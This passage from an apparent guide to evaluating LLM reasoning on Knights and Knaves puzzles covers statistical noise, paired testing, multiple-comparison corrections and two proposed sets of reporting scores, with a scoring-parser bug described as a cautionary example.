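Having the model answer each puzzle several times can further reduce the number of pairs needed. If 0.09 of the variance comes from the randomness of sampling, averaging four answers to each version cuts that part to 0.0225, and about 250 pairs are enough. On real benchmarks, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that combining pairing with averaging could reveal differences several times smaller. Lowering the sampling temperature is a poor alternative. Miller points out that it changes the model's behaviour, and gives an example in which it triples the variance that averaging cannot remove.

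Five rewordings each of 80 puzzles are less informative than one rewording each of 400, because a model that finds a puzzle hard will probably fail several versions of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions, along with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by ignoring such groups.

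Running many tests also produces false alarms. If a developer tries seven kinds of change that have no real effect, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Model rankings have the same problem. In a public comparison that *evalci* (2026) re-analysed, a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

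The audit's eight-person set is too small to show whether accuracy declines steadily as puzzles grow or drops suddenly beyond the trained sizes. Accuracy fell from 70% on seven-person puzzles to 55% on eight-person puzzles, but the interval for that drop runs from 3 to 27 points. That range includes the 11-point drop already seen between six and seven people.

### What mixed results allow someone to conclude

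Real audits rarely come out the same way on every test.

| Result | Strongest conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with valid steps that the answer doesn't depend on | The model can solve these puzzles and can write sound derivations for them | How it finds the answers, since it doesn't need the derivations |
| Accurate, with invalid steps that the answer depends on | The text helps the model reach its answers, but is not a sound argument for them | Whether the errors are harmless slips, or the text carries information that a reader can't see |
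| Valid steps that the answer depends on, but failure on larger puzzles | The model reasons soundly in writing within the tested sizes | Whether the method breaks down, small errors accumulate or the model runs out of tokens |
| Every test passed, but only on small puzzles | The model has a reliable, sound way of solving small puzzles | Whether it has a general method, since it may have practised nearly every small puzzle in some form |

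The first result is good enough for a developer who wants a model that can justify its answers, but not for someone who plans to monitor a model by reading its traces. With the second result, a reader who trusts the trace will learn wrong deductions, even though the model would perform worse without it.

For the third result, the developer can next find the first invalid step in each failed trace. If the error rate per step stays the same as puzzles grow, accumulated errors are the likely cause. A jump in the rate just beyond the trained sizes suggests that the method itself doesn't work on larger puzzles. The fourth result is especially weak for two-person puzzles, because there are only 108 logically different ones. The developer can withhold some of their truth tables from training, but should also test sizes with too many possibilities for the training set to cover most of them.

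### Two guides to reporting

*Measuring AI Reasoning* ranks claims by the evidence behind them. At Level 0, a paper reports only answers. At Level 1, it also shows traces but does not test them. At Level 2, it measures whether the steps are valid, preferably with a program. The guide proposes two scores for this. The step validity rate is the average share of valid steps in a trace, and the verified solution rate is the share of traces in which every step is valid:

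VSR = (1/N) Σⱼ Πₜ vⱼₜ

where N is the number of traces and vⱼₜ is 1 if step t of trace j is valid and 0 otherwise. The two can differ a great deal on long traces, where small error rates add up. The formula also gives full credit to a trace that stops early or reaches no answer, as long as the steps it does contain are valid. It is therefore safer to report the share of puzzles with both a correct answer and a valid trace, which is 74% in the invented audit.

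The guide recommends two further measures where possible. The first is the share of deliberate changes to the steps that alter the answer as expected. This share understates how much a model relies on its steps if the model corrects inserted errors. The second is accuracy averaged over a series of token limits. This average is higher for models that answer early, including those that hardly need to write. If the five cuts in the invented audit were treated as token limits, the average would be 86% for three-person puzzles and 27% for seven-person puzzles, even though the written steps matter far more for the seven-person puzzles.

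Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, propose six scores that require no access to weights.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of right answers |
| Consistency | Agreement between three answers to the same question |
| Robustness | Share of rewordings answered correctly, among questions the model first got right |
| Local coherence | Absence of contradictions between neighbouring sentences |
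| Efficiency | Correctness balanced against length |
| Stability | Similarity in meaning between three responses to the same question |

The researchers tested seven models on 975 questions. Across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, local coherence had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.083). Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, had the highest coherence and the lowest accuracy. The researchers accept that the coherence score does not measure whether the whole argument is valid or whether the answer depends on it. A one-sentence response scores perfectly.

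The coherence score suits logic puzzles particularly badly. It could penalize a proof by contradiction, which may say "Suppose Zoey is a knight" and reject this in the next sentence. It would also overlook a missing deduction, because an omission contradicts nothing. The robustness score needs adapting too, because it relies on questions reworded by swapping synonyms, reordering clauses and translating them into French and back. Any of these changes could alter a puzzle's logic, so a program should solve each new version.

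The paper also describes a scoring bug that other testers should look for. An early version accepted the correct answer even when it was only part of other text, so "5" matched "25", which inflated accuracy. On Knights and Knaves, a similar parser might find "Oliver is a knight" inside "It is false that Oliver is a knight". After Şenol and colleagues fixed this bug and a related flaw in the consistency score, correctness, consistency, robustness and efficiency were strongly correlated. Good results on all four are therefore weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

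The guides differ mainly in what they treat as essential. *Measuring AI Reasoning* requires verified steps and, where possible, evidence that the answer depends on them. Its scores would not reveal that a model gives a different answer on each attempt or fails when the roles are renamed. Şenol and colleagues would detect both problems, but could give high scores to a model that writes smooth, irrelevant text and finds its answers some other way.

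A report on a puzzle model can combine the tests by giving accuracy on repeated and altered puzzles, the share of answers that are both correct and validly derived, and accuracy with the trace partly or fully removed. *Measuring AI Reasoning* also recommends reporting the prompt format, temperature, token limit, number of attempts and any tools, and providing a puzzle generator and checker that others can run. Neither guide's scores include a comparison with the untrained model or a test with a planted hint, so they can't show what training added or whether the trace leaves out something that influenced the answer.
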